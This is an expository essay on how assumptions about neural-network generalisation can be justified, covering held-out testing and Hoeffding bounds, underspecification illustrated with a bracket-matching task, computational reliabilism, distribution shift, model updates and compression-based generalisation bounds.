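# Justifying assumptions about how neural networks generalise without a mechanistic account

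## What is assumed when a network is expected to generalise

In machine learning, generalisation is the behaviour of a trained neural network on inputs outside its training data. Nearly every practical use of a network depends on it. A hospital, for example, runs a network on a new patient's scan and acts on the result, usually without anyone knowing how the network produced it. Machine learning researchers and philosophers of science disagree about when this reliance is justified and whether justifying it requires understanding the network's inner workings. Some of the disagreement is genuine, but some arises because people use the word "generalisation" for several different expectations.

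### Training, testing and shift

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training starts from random parameters. A program runs the network on an example, computes how far the output is from the correct answer (the loss), and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. After many repetitions over many examples, the network gives mostly correct answers, but nobody has written down the rule it uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that result.

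A small artificial task illustrates the consequences. A network has to accept or reject strings of round brackets, and there are two rules it might plausibly learn. In what follows, o(j) is the number of opening brackets among the first j symbols of a string, c(j) is the number of closing brackets among them, and n is the string's length.

- Counting rule: accept if o(n) = c(n).
- Nesting rule: accept if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n.

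The extra condition in the nesting rule means that no bracket may close before one has opened. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()(", which has three opening brackets and one closing bracket. They disagree on "))((". The counting rule accepts it because it has two of each bracket, but the nesting rule rejects it because it starts with a closing bracket. Suppose the developer builds the training set so that every string in it satisfies both rules or neither, which excludes strings like "))((". A network can then get a perfect score by following either rule.

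Developers usually check a trained network with a held-out test, setting some examples aside before training and measuring the network's performance on them afterwards. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. It guards against memorisation, since a network that had only stored its training examples would do badly on new ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe the average error on the test examples as an estimate of the expected error, meaning the average error over an unlimited supply of examples from the same source. The estimate is sound if the test examples played no part in producing the network, are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and are numerous enough.

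All three conditions can hold in the bracket task and the test will still not show which rule the network learned. The counting rule and the nesting rule return the same answer for every string the source can produce, so their average errors are equal on a test of any size, and so are their expected errors. A larger test reduces sampling noise but cannot distinguish the two rules.

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a network was trained or tested on and the inputs it receives in use. Two examples from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) are a vision model trained on daytime pictures that has to work at night, and a car designed for American roads that is imported to the UK. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of shift. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the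 right answer for each input stays the same, as when the bracket network starts to receive strings like "))((". In a label shift, the share of acceptable strings changes, say from one in two to one in ten, but acceptable and unacceptable strings each look as they did before, so the two rules still agree on all of them. In a concept shift, the right answers themselves change, perhaps because users decide to tolerate unclosed brackets at the end of a string. A developer could test the network under a label shift and see no loss of accuracy, but still not know how it handles "))((".

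### Three claims under one name

Someone who says that the bracket network "generalises well" may mean that it will be right about as often on new strings from the same source as it was in the test. A held-out test directly supports this claim about average performance, without any knowledge of the network's internals. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general pattern as M ∧ A → I, where M is the measured performance, I is the conclusion someone wants to draw, and A is the additional assumptions that conclusion requires. For average performance on the same source, A contains only the three conditions above, and a careful developer can do a good deal to secure them.

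If a claim covers behaviour under changed conditions, the network is expected to be right about "))((" too, so A has to include something about which rule the network learned, or about how the new strings relate to the old. Among all strings with m opening and m closing brackets, a fraction 1/(m + 1) are properly nested. Suppose the nesting rule is correct and the new strings are random arrangements of twenty opening and twenty closing brackets. A network that follows the counting rule will then be wrong on an average of twenty out of every twenty-one, even though it made no errors on the test.

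Researchers call this condition underspecification, in which several solutions fit the training and test data but behave differently on other inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, the source of the bracket example, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 networks that all reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings but followed different rules on the excluded ones. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that this possibility alone means standard testing cannot assure the safety of widely deployed, generally intelligent systems.

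The remaining claim is about how the network works internally. A network that follows the nesting rule on every string might keep a running tally of open brackets and reject the string if the tally ever drops below zero or doesn't end at zero. It might instead repeatedly delete every adjacent pair "()" and accept the string if nothing is left. The two procedures always give the same answer, so even a record of the network's output on every possible input would not show which one it uses.

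A related bracket task gives some evidence that a network's accuracy does not determine its internal workings. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to predict closing brackets, and all of them reached at least 97% accuracy on familiar data. Their attention patterns, which record how heavily the network draws on each earlier symbol, still varied widely, even between networks that differed only in their random starting parameters. An attention pattern is only one trace of a computation, so this variation does not prove that the networks ran different algorithms, but it does mean that a good score is a poor guide to what an investigator will find inside a network.

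Few users of a network care about its internals for their own sake. Most want to know how it will behave when conditions change, and the main dispute is whether they first have to establish something about its internals.

### Hume's problem

Inferring a network's behaviour on new strings from its behaviour on earlier ones is an instance of the problem of induction. Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of his 1748 *Enquiry*, asked why people should expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because earlier loaves did. The inference needs a further premise, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls the Uniformity Principle. Pure reasoning cannot prove this premise, because we can conceive of a poisonous loaf without contradiction. Experience cannot prove it without circularity, because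 every argument from experience already supposes "that the future will be conformable to the past". Hume accepted that people draw such inferences and did not advise them to stop; he attributed the practice to habit.

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) consider functions that assign one of k answers to each of n inputs. If a learner has seen the answers for m of the inputs, k^(n−m) functions fit those answers. For any unseen input, equal numbers of these functions give each of the k possible answers.

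For example, of the sixteen bracket strings of length four, two satisfy both rules and ten satisfy neither. If a training set contains all twelve, the missing strings are "())(", ")(()", ")()(" and "))((". With two possible answers for each, 2⁴ = 16 functions fit the training data perfectly. One is the counting rule, which accepts all four missing strings, and another is the nesting rule, which rejects all four. The other fourteen are mixtures, such as the function that accepts a missing string only if it begins with an opening bracket. Eight of the sixteen functions accept "))((" and eight reject it, so a learner with no preference among them can do no better than guess at random.

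Any learner that does better than chance must therefore have an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. A natural suggestion is that the bias should favour simple rules, but which rules are simple depends on the measure. The counting rule looks simpler than the nesting rule because it needs one comparison at the end of the string, while the nesting rule needs one at every position. A programmer may find the nesting rule simpler, because "properly nested" is a single familiar idea to them. Ebtekar and colleagues make the general point that the length of a description depends on the language used to write it.

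The past success of a preference for simple rules does not logically justify expecting it to succeed again. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same count to a series of learning problems and show that the problems already solved leave every possibility open for the next one. Justifying the preference by its past success is therefore circular, as in Hume's problem of induction. Ebtekar and colleagues propose favouring rules that are short to specify given all the information a learner already has. This is also an inductive bias, though they defend it at length.

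Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems, and they are easy to read too much into. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) that anyone who tries to justify a learning algorithm's conclusions completely will soon leave machine learning and reach the original problem of induction, which the theorems do not make any deeper. That seems right, and it means that no party to the dispute can offer a justification free of assumptions, including those who insist on looking inside the network. An investigator who has traced how a network handles a thousand strings still assumes that the same parts will do the same work on the next one. It is therefore more useful to ask which assumption each party is making and what supports it.

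### Kinds of evidence

Black-box evidence comes from a model's inputs and outputs alone. The held-out test is its most common form, but a tester who suspects the counting rule can also try a chosen input, such as "))((". If the network rejects the string, that rules out the counting rule, which no amount of held-out testing could have done. It also rules out seven of the fourteen mixtures, leaving the other seven and the nesting rule. But the tester had to know which string to try, which was possible here because the two candidate rules were known from the start. Nobody has a list of the rules that a network reading chest scans might have learned.

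A theory of training explains which solutions training tends to produce, and applying it doesn't require inspecting the particular model. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the mathematics of deep learning, frames this as a question about the training algorithm's implicit preference. For the bracket network, such a theory would use the network's size, the training method and the data to predict whether the counting rule or the nesting rule is more likely. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used a theory of this sort to choose extra training strings that both rules classify the same way, and training on these strings changed the share of networks that ended up with each rule. Such predictions describe a tendency over many training runs, so the one network that somebody is about to rely on may be an exception.

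A mechanistic account explains a trained model's behaviour by the causal roles of its internal parts. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that seeks such accounts, works from the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. Sharkey and colleagues say that people understand a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as closer control.

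A probe, one of three tools that recur in this work, is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a piece of information from a model's internal state. In the bracket network, a researcher might train a probe to detect from the activations whether closing brackets have outnumbered opening ones at any point. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes detect correlations, not causes.

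To learn about causes, researchers use interventions, which are deliberate changes to the model's internal state, and observe how the output changes. For example, while the network processes a properly nested string, they might overwrite the activations that seem to hold the running tally with values that indicate a faulty string, and check whether the network now rejects the nested string. An ablation is an intervention that removes or neutralises an internal part, for instance by replacing its output with an average value. If a network that used to reject "))((" accepts it after an ablation, the ablated part was probably helping to enforce the nesting rule, at least on that string.

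There are four views of what a person needs before relying on a network in untested conditions. The most permissive is that a good test record is enough, whether or not anyone knows why the network passes. Others would rely on a theory of training that gives reason to expect one solution over others before anyone examines the trained network. Stricter critics require a causal account of the trained network itself, since two networks with the same test record and the same training may still work differently. Li and colleagues defend a position between these, that signs inside a network can predict what it will do on new inputs even when they do not explain it.

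## The view that a tested record is enough

The case for relying on a tested record begins with a result from probability theory that has nothing to do with neural networks. Suppose a developer finishes training a network and then runs it on n new examples, drawn independently from a single source. Let p be the network's error rate on that source, which nobody knows, and let p̂ be the share of the n examples that it gets wrong. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured rate is off by t or more:

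P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

A developer who will accept a 5% chance of being misled can set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for t, which gives t = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 10,000 examples, t is about 0.0136, or 1.4 percentage points. If the network gets 3% of them wrong, then at 95% confidence its true error rate lies between about 1.6% and 4.4%. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

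The formula depends only on the number of examples and the margin, so the guarantee is the same whether the network has a thousand parameters or a trillion, and whether the bracket network follows the counting rule or the nesting rule. The strongest point in favour of the view is that a developer can quantify the risk for new inputs from the same source without examining the model's internals.

Grote, Genin and Sullivan point out in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, a survey of the statistical and philosophical literature, that the 95% guarantee holds only before anyone draws the sample. Afterwards the developer has one particular set of examples, which may be unrepresentative, and the theorem shows only that such sets are rare. The guarantee also assumes that the examples are independent. If the 10,000 examples are twenty scans from each of 500 patients, and the network tends to be right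 or wrong about all of a patient's scans together, the effective number of examples is closer to 500 and the margin is about six points.

Grote and colleagues also insist that a developer can use a test set only once. Suppose the developer scores 100 finished networks on the same 10,000 examples and keeps the best. Any of the 100 may have scored well by luck, so the chance that at least one score is off by a given margin can be up to 100 times the bound for a single network. To keep that chance under 5%, the margin has to grow from 1.4 points to about 2.0, which is a tolerable increase. The problem is worse if the developer keeps adjusting a network in response to its test score, because the test examples then become a kind of training data, and a high score on them may reflect memorisation.

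Hoeffding's inequality gives loose bounds for rare failures. Estimating an error rate to within one in a million would take nearly two trillion examples. A tester who has seen no failures can get a much tighter bound. If the failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn = ln 20, or about 3, so at 95% confidence the failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.1%. A bound of one in a million takes about 3 million trials, and someone has to check every result. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 4.7 million.

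### Computational reliabilism

An error rate describes a model's outputs over a whole source of examples, but a doctor looking at one scan wants a reason to believe the output for that scan. Reliabilism, a family of theories in the philosophy of knowledge, bases such a reason on the reliability of the process behind the output. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), reliabilists think that any adequate account of justified belief has to mention this kind of reliability. People trust their eyesight because it is reliable, although few of them could explain how it works. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* suggests that people in general already take this attitude to machine learning without saying so.

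The version of the theory that philosophers most often apply to algorithms came out of a debate about computer simulations. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know every part of it that matters for justifying its result. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, accept that most scientific computing is opaque in this sense, since no human could check every step of a large simulation in a reasonable time. They argue that the results can still be trustworthy because scientists can draw on evidence from outside the computation: checks of the software and its results, tests of whether results survive changes in the assumptions, the past successes and failures of similar methods, and expert knowledge.

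*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends this theory, computational reliabilism, to machine learning. It contrasts two definitions of when a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output.

- Transparency: someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm arrived at the output, and the person has reasons to believe that it really did arrive that way.
- Reliability: the output came from a reliable algorithmic system, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time. To achieve this, people must have specified, coded, implemented and maintained the system in accordance with a range of reliability indicators.

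A reliability indicator is a method, metric or practice outside the algorithm that supports belief in its reliability. Durán describes three types. Technical performance includes accuracy, but also how developers collected their data, chose the design and handled errors. His example of failure is Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses after its software was inadequately tested. Computer-based scientific practice concerns the knowledge that goes into a system. BenevolentAI, which searches medical literature and drug data, identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Durán finds this suggestion more credible than he would if it came from a system that had only found correlations, because BenevolentAI works with known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs. The social construction of reliability is the process of a community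 debating the outputs. Other researchers warned that baricitinib might weaken some patients' defences against viruses, and the team behind the finding largely agreed.

Durán thinks that evidence from outside the algorithm is enough. That evidence must include test scores, but no single indicator, not even a good test score, is enough on its own. He admits that he has no general method for weighing the indicators when they conflict.

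The scientific-practice indicator fits neural networks poorly. BenevolentAI's designers built known relationships into it, whereas a network trained directly on scans may have nothing comparable built in. Durán accepts that such a system can still give people justified beliefs if the relevant experts then assess its outputs, but he notes that this shifts the reliability from the algorithm to a human. A hospital that wants to act on the network's output without that assessment therefore can't rely on this justification.

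Durán uses "reliability" to mean a propensity and not only a track record. He takes the idea from Alston (1995), who observes in *How to Think about Reliability* that a new thermometer can be perfectly reliable before anyone has used it. Conversely, a method that has run once and happened to be right has a flawless record but may still be very unreliable. In Alston's words, a reliable instrument "would usually deliver favorable results over an appropriate range of cases". A record is therefore evidence of reliability, and its strength depends on how the recorded cases relate to the appropriate range. If that range is just the source of the test examples, Hoeffding's inequality connects the record to performance over the range. For any wider range, the reliabilist needs further assumptions, which are the A in Freiesleben and Zezulka's formula.

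"Most of the time" is also a weak standard where one mistake can be a disaster. Durán credits Humphreys with observing that some errors are statistically insignificant but serious, and the rule of three indicates roughly how much testing is needed to exclude them.

### The face classifier

Durán's main example of a score that failed to justify belief comes from a network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to sort faces into criminals and non-criminals. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people with no convictions and the rest of people who had convictions or were wanted for crimes. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure called AUC. This means that, for one photograph picked at random from each group, there is about a 95% chance that the network gives the higher "criminal" score to the one from the convicted or wanted group. Durán describes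 the result less precisely, as classifying faces correctly about 95% of the time.

Wu and Zhang also checked whether the network had overfitted, meaning that it had learned quirks of its training examples that would not help with new ones. They retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. The original result therefore probably reflected some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Wu and Zhang concluded that they had found a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

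Durán denies that the score justified believing that a particular person was a criminal. A badly mistaken theory can predict accurately, as Ptolemy's astronomy did, and developers can artificially raise accuracy through their choice of data and settings. His most important reason is that the network's two categories had no connection with what criminologists, psychologists and lawyers know. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, but the network classified people only by their faces. Durán also doesn't think that transparency would have helped. Wu and Zhang could have identified the internal functions that produced a classification, but citing those functions to support the same classification would be circular.

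This dismissal of transparency is too quick, because an investigator who found that the network was picking up some trace of where each set of photographs came from would have an excellent reason to distrust it. Durán concedes in a footnote that a defender of explanation methods could argue similarly.

The example also counts less against testing than it seems to. A properly conducted held-out test would support the claim that the network can sort further photographs from the same two collections about as well as it sorted the test photographs. Wu and Zhang drew a conclusion about faces and criminality in general, which required them to assume that nothing else distinguished the collections. The mistake lay in that assumption, and a defender of testing can say so without giving up their view.

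A harder case for Durán would be if the classifier kept being right about new photographs in many countries. It would then be reliable, and its outputs would justify belief, if reliability is just being right most of the time, but not if a system must also satisfy the indicators, because it would still have no connection to anything known about crime. Durán could answer that, without such a connection, nobody has grounds to expect the success to continue. That is probably his best reply, but it means that background knowledge provides much of the justification that the record was supposed to provide.

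### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors have long relied on treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations, meanwhile, have sometimes led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, and only a series of clinical trials showed that this theory was false.

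The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that opaque algorithms should be tested the way medicine tests treatments whose mechanisms are unknown. Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, set out his argument as an analogy. Much knowledge about drugs consists of associations between a treatment and a benefit, with little theory behind them and often no known mechanism. Researchers still establish that drugs work through randomised controlled trials, which assign patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison group. Machine learning models also pick up associations without an explicit theory and in ways nobody can follow, so on this argument trials should be able to establish their reliability too.

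*The Allure of Simplicity* calls the reasoning behind this view a consistency argument, that machine learning models should meet the same evidential standards as other medical interventions. It finds the argument in London's work and in a 2021 paper by Durán and Karin Jongsma, which applies computational reliabilism to medical algorithms. According to Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, this implies that when a doctor and an algorithm disagree about a patient, the doctor should defer to whichever of them is more reliable. He objects that it is often unclear which is more reliable in the cases where people actually use these systems.

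Researchers have begun to run such trials. Ratti and Zuchowski describe one that randomly assigned 80,033 women attending breast cancer screening to have their mammograms read either by two people or by one person with an AI system. Early results showed similar cancer detection rates in the two groups and much less work for staff in the AI group. A trial like this is still black-box evidence, but unlike a held-out test, it measures what clinicians and the model achieve together. That matters because clinicians combine a model's output with other information and sometimes overrule it, so the model's accuracy alone does not determine how patients fare.

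The analogy may not prove as much as London wants. Ratti and Zuchowski point out that trials work even though drug knowledge is associationist, untheoretical and opaque, not because it is. Showing that machine learning has the same three features therefore gives no reason to expect trials to work there. They think the comparison is more useful as a source of research strategies, which then have to be shown to work in the new field.

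Drug trials are useful partly because a tablet made next year will contain the same molecule as the tablets in the trial, and human bodies will respond to it in much the same way. But a neural network and its inputs can both change within months.

### When the source of inputs changes

Grote and colleagues note that the guarantee no longer holds when a network receives inputs from another source. Their example is a model that learned to recognise COVID-19 from its early symptoms. As the virus mutated, many of those symptoms lost their predictive value.

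Even a mild shift can change how reliable an output is. Suppose, generously, that the face classifier correctly classified 95% of the people in each group. About two in five of Wu and Zhang's photographs showed "criminals", so about 93% of the people it flagged in their collection would belong to that group. In a town where one person in a hundred belonged to it, the figure would be about 16%, so most of the people flagged would be flagged wrongly even though the network's error rate had not changed.

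A tester can still put limits on a network's error rate, but only if they know what share of the new inputs is unfamiliar. Suppose a network has a 1% error rate on inputs from the source it was tested on, and that in use 95% of its inputs come from that source and 5% from elsewhere. Its overall error rate must lie between 0.95%, if it gets every unfamiliar input right, and 5.95%, if it gets them all wrong. The tester can calculate this range without knowing the network's internals, but it is too wide to be useful when most inputs are unfamiliar.

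Reliabilists can reply that models should also be tested under changed conditions. Durán and Formanek's list already includes robustness analysis, and Grote and colleagues describe how it works for machine learning. Testers specify what may change, how far it can reasonably be expected to change, and how much accuracy they can accept losing given how serious errors would be. They then try the model on data from elsewhere and retrain it where it fails. This is sensible, but each additional test extends the statistical guarantee to only one more source. Testers also have to think of that source and collect examples from it, which they could not have done for patients with a COVID-19 variant that did not yet exist.

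The other reply is to claim only local reliability, which Durán accepts may be all an algorithm has. He cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments and had some success in the United States, though reporters found that IBM had exaggerated many of its claims. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to the judgement of local clinicians. This was a reason not to assume that the American record applied there, though the disagreement doesn't prove that Watson was wrong. A reliabilist can defend a purely local claim, provided they can say where the algorithm stops being reliable.

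### Which cases count

Philosophers had noticed the difficulty of choosing the range of cases over which to judge reliability long before they applied reliabilism to neural networks. Alston says that the range should contain enough cases, that they should vary in the ways that matter, and that they should be "of the sort we typically encounter". We don't fault a thermometer because it would not work on the sun. He admits that the boundary of the typical is vague and can move, but thinks this is about the right amount of vagueness for the concept. That may be true for thermometers, but when a network is moved to a new hospital, the dispute is about whether the new patients are of the typical sort.

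A related difficulty, the generality problem, is that every use of a method belongs to many classes at once. A scan that a network classifies may be a chest scan, a scan from a particular machine and a scan of a woman over eighty, and the network's error rate may differ for each class. Hatherley makes the same point about comparing doctors with algorithms. The result can depend on whether the comparison covers the whole population, the local community or the patients with a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison.

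Choosing the narrowest class makes the estimates less precise. If a developer divides 10,000 test examples equally among 100 groups of patients, each group has 100 examples, and the margin of error grows from 1.4 points for the full set to nearly 14 for a single group. For the developer to be 95% confident about all 100 groups at once, the margin for each would have to be about 20 points.

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman, whose proposal Grote and colleagues summarise, suggests measuring reliability over cases similar to the one at hand. The range of cases has to be large enough that the connection between the input and a correct output is no accident. This deals well with a network that is accurate for one group of patients and poor for another. But it requires a measure of similarity, and the obvious measures can mislead. Swapping the last two symbols of "()()" gives "())(", which looks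 much the same. A network that follows the counting rule accepts both strings, but if the nesting rule is the correct one, it is right only about the first. Attackers exploit the same weakness in image classifiers by making changes that are too small for people to see but cause serious errors.

Alston's own solution to the generality problem is that the relevant class depends on the function at work when a person forms a belief, meaning which features of the situation the person's mind takes into account and how they affect the result. In recognising a maple tree, for instance, certain shapes and colours count and the roughness of the bark may not. Applied to networks, this means that the relevant class depends on which features the network uses. Testers can sometimes identify those features from the outside by trying chosen inputs, but counting successes is not enough, so they may well want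 to look inside the network too.

### Models that change after the test

When inputs change, the usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent data, but the retrained model is, strictly speaking, a different network from the one that was tested. Retraining can change a model's behaviour considerably even when the new data differ little from the old, and Hatherley notes that adding data sometimes lowers overall accuracy.

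Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and receives one diagnosis. After an update, the doctor enters the details of another patient, identical in every relevant respect, and receives a different one. He calls this problem update opacity. Even experts who inspect the system cannot say why the two versions give different outputs for the same input. A similar problem arises when two hospitals update their copies of a system separately on local data, and a doctor who works at both gets conflicting advice.

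The obvious reliabilist response is to test again after every update. Durán can hardly object, since his definition already requires people to maintain a system properly. A new held-out test, ideally on new examples, restores the guarantee for average performance, but it can take a lot of work. A developer with 3 million failure-free trials has to start again with each release or argue that the update changed too little to matter, which the old record cannot show.

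Hatherley objects that retesting an updated system does not show doctors when to trust it. Two versions of a system that answers yes or no can each score 95% on the same test and still disagree on as many as one case in ten, if they make their mistakes on different patients. People who work with a system learn when to trust it and when to overrule it, and an update can make that experience misleading. In research that Hatherley cites, the joint performance of people and models fell sharply after updates and recovered only as users learned how the new version behaved.

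A reliabilist can answer that all of this can be measured without an account of the model's internals. Developers can calculate a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right, and hold back any update that scores too low. In the worst case just described, the score would be about 95%. They can also test the doctor and the system together, as in the screening trial. These are good answers to the safety problem. But they don't help the doctor decide which of two conflicting diagnoses to believe unless the new version has a better record on patients of that kind, and then the doctor must again decide which kind is relevant.

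Critics of this view also face a charge of double standards, because human experts change their minds, and doctors follow revised guidelines without always knowing the reasons for the revision. Hatherley replies that an expert can answer questions about a change of opinion, and that a single model may affect millions of decisions. The point about scale seems stronger to me, because people are not always right about why they changed their minds.

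Grote and colleagues have a more general doubt about computational reliabilism. It appeals to expert knowledge and a history of successful use, which assumes that the field has settled standards for judging evidence. Machine learning tends to unsettle those standards when a field adopts it. People disagree, for example, about how much weight judges should give to an algorithm's estimate of risk. The theory may therefore take for granted the kind of judgement it was meant to support. Grote and colleagues add that no widely accepted mathematical theory explains when and why deep networks generalise well, so a developer who wants a formal guarantee has little to rely on beyond the test itself.

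## The view that a theory of training is enough

Engineers often trust a product without taking it apart because they know what the process that made it tends to produce. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare AI development with industrial chemical synthesis, in which a chemist who controls the reactants, the catalyst and the conditions can predict the product. AI developers similarly control the data, the network's design and the training method, and they can predict roughly how well the network will score, but not yet its exact properties and capabilities. A theory of training would fill this gap, and a developer who had one might be entitled to assume something about a network's behaviour in new conditions without looking inside it.

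### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

According to the no-free-lunch theorem, all learning methods make the same number of errors on unseen inputs, on average over every possible assignment of answers to those inputs. This can seem to make such a theory impossible. In the bracket task, the nesting rule, the counting rule and guessing each get two of the four missing strings right, on average over the sixteen functions that fit the training strings.

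The average weights every function equally, which amounts to assuming that the answers already seen carry no information about the others. Most of these functions have no pattern. With thirty unseen strings there are 2³⁰ functions, a little over a billion, but only about a million descriptions are shorter than 20 bits, so fewer than one function in a thousand has a description that short. If the tasks people care about come mainly from this small group, a method that prefers short descriptions will do better than one that doesn't.

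The no-free-lunch theorem implies that nobody can use facts about training to show that a network's answers are correct without also assuming something about the task. But predicting what the network will answer only requires knowing how training works, and the theorem doesn't rule that out. Suppose a theory established that training on the restricted bracket strings nearly always produces the counting rule. A developer could then predict that the network will accept "))((", whether or not it should, and decide not to use the network.

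### Networks that fit random labels

Classical learning theory approached generalisation through capacity, the range of functions a learning method can produce. A method that can produce only a few functions is unlikely to fit many examples by luck, so a good fit is evidence that it will do well on new ones. Standard measures of capacity grow with the number of parameters, which makes the success of large networks puzzling. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse (2023) writes that we should by default expect a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points to do very badly on new points, whereas a network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 pictures of handwritten digits does well on new pictures.

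Perhaps many of the network's parameters are redundant, so it can produce far fewer functions than their number suggests. Chiyuan Zhang, Bengio, Hardt and colleagues tested how much networks can fit in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017). They took a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten categories, replaced the labels with random ones and trained ordinary image networks on them. The networks reached zero training error. Because random labels follow no pattern, the networks could do no better than chance on new images, so they would be wrong nine times out of ten. With the real labels, the same kinds of network generalised well.

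This result rules out explanations based on capacity alone. With random labels, the gap between training error and true error is about 90 percentage points. A bound that depends only on the network's design and the number of examples has the same value for real and random labels, so it must be at least that large for the real labels too. Researchers call a bound vacuous if it is too loose to exclude any outcome. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) cites Zhang and colleagues' work among the evidence that classical bounds are often vacuous for modern networks.

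### Bounds based on compression

A better bound has to depend on what a particular network learned, and one way to measure this is by how far the network can be compressed. Before training, the developer fixes a code that gives every possible network its own string of bits, such that no string is the beginning of another. Let K be the length of the trained network's string, n the number of independent training examples, and δ the chance of being misled that the developer will accept. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ:

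true error − training error ≤ √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

A developer who picks the best of 100 networks by test score has to divide the acceptable risk among the 100 candidates. The proof similarly divides the risk, δ, among all possible networks, giving each one a share of δ × 2^(−K). The code ensures that these shares add up to no more than δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a given network's training error understates its true error by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to the network's share and solving for t gives the formula. A network with a shorter description gets a larger share of the risk and therefore a tighter bound.

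Suppose there are a million training examples and δ is 0.05. For a network that compresses to 100,000 bits, the gap is at most about 0.19, so a training error of 3% guarantees a true error below about 22%. At 10 million bits, the bound is about 1.86, which is vacuous because no gap can exceed 1. The bound is informative only if the network compresses to fewer than about 2.9 bits per training example. A network with a million parameters, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 16 million bits before compression.

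Unlike capacity, this measure can distinguish a network trained on random labels from one trained on real labels. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels in ten categories effectively contains them, so for nearly every labelling, describing the network takes at least about 166,000 bits, even given the images. The resulting bound is about 1.07, which is vacuous, as it should be for random labels. Real labels follow patterns, so a network that fits them may compress to far fewer bits.

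Compression bounds are a type of PAC-Bayes bound. The developer chooses a prior, a probability distribution over possible networks, before seeing the data, and the bound gets looser the further the trained result departs from it. In the compression bound, the prior gives each network a weight proportional to 2^(−K). The prior doesn't have to be true of the world, because a badly chosen one makes the bound loose but not false. This makes the bounds consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, since they don't guarantee that there is a simple network that fits the data.

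### What the newest bounds cover

Most language models have far too many parameters for this formula to work directly. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, avoid this problem by starting from an existing language model and bounding only the change made by further training with reinforcement learning. In this training, the model produces answers, a program scores them, and high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. Because the original model was fixed beforehand, the description only has to cover the update to its parameters.

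Let m be the number of training prompts, s the number of answers sampled for each, and C the number of bits in the compressed update. If rewards run from 0 to 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

expected reward ≥ average training reward − (1 + 1/√s) √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

Suppose there are 10,000 prompts with 100 answers each, and δ is 0.05. An update of a million 16-bit numbers gives a penalty of about 26, which is useless for a reward that cannot exceed 1. A 100-bit update gives a penalty of about 0.07.

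Zhu and colleagues obtain such small updates in stages. They first train a teacher model with no tight limit on its size, then train a much smaller update to imitate the teacher, and then round off the numbers in that update. This is allowed because the theorem depends only on the finished update, not on the method used to find it. The resulting updates kept 84–97% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning and were on average 14,796 times more compressible. Across mathematics, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and writing database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the accuracy measured for the fine-tuned models, and 9–51% above that of the original models.

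This degree of compression is less surprising given a result in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that the single most important direction in a reinforcement learning update recovered over 99% of the gains in reasoning performance.

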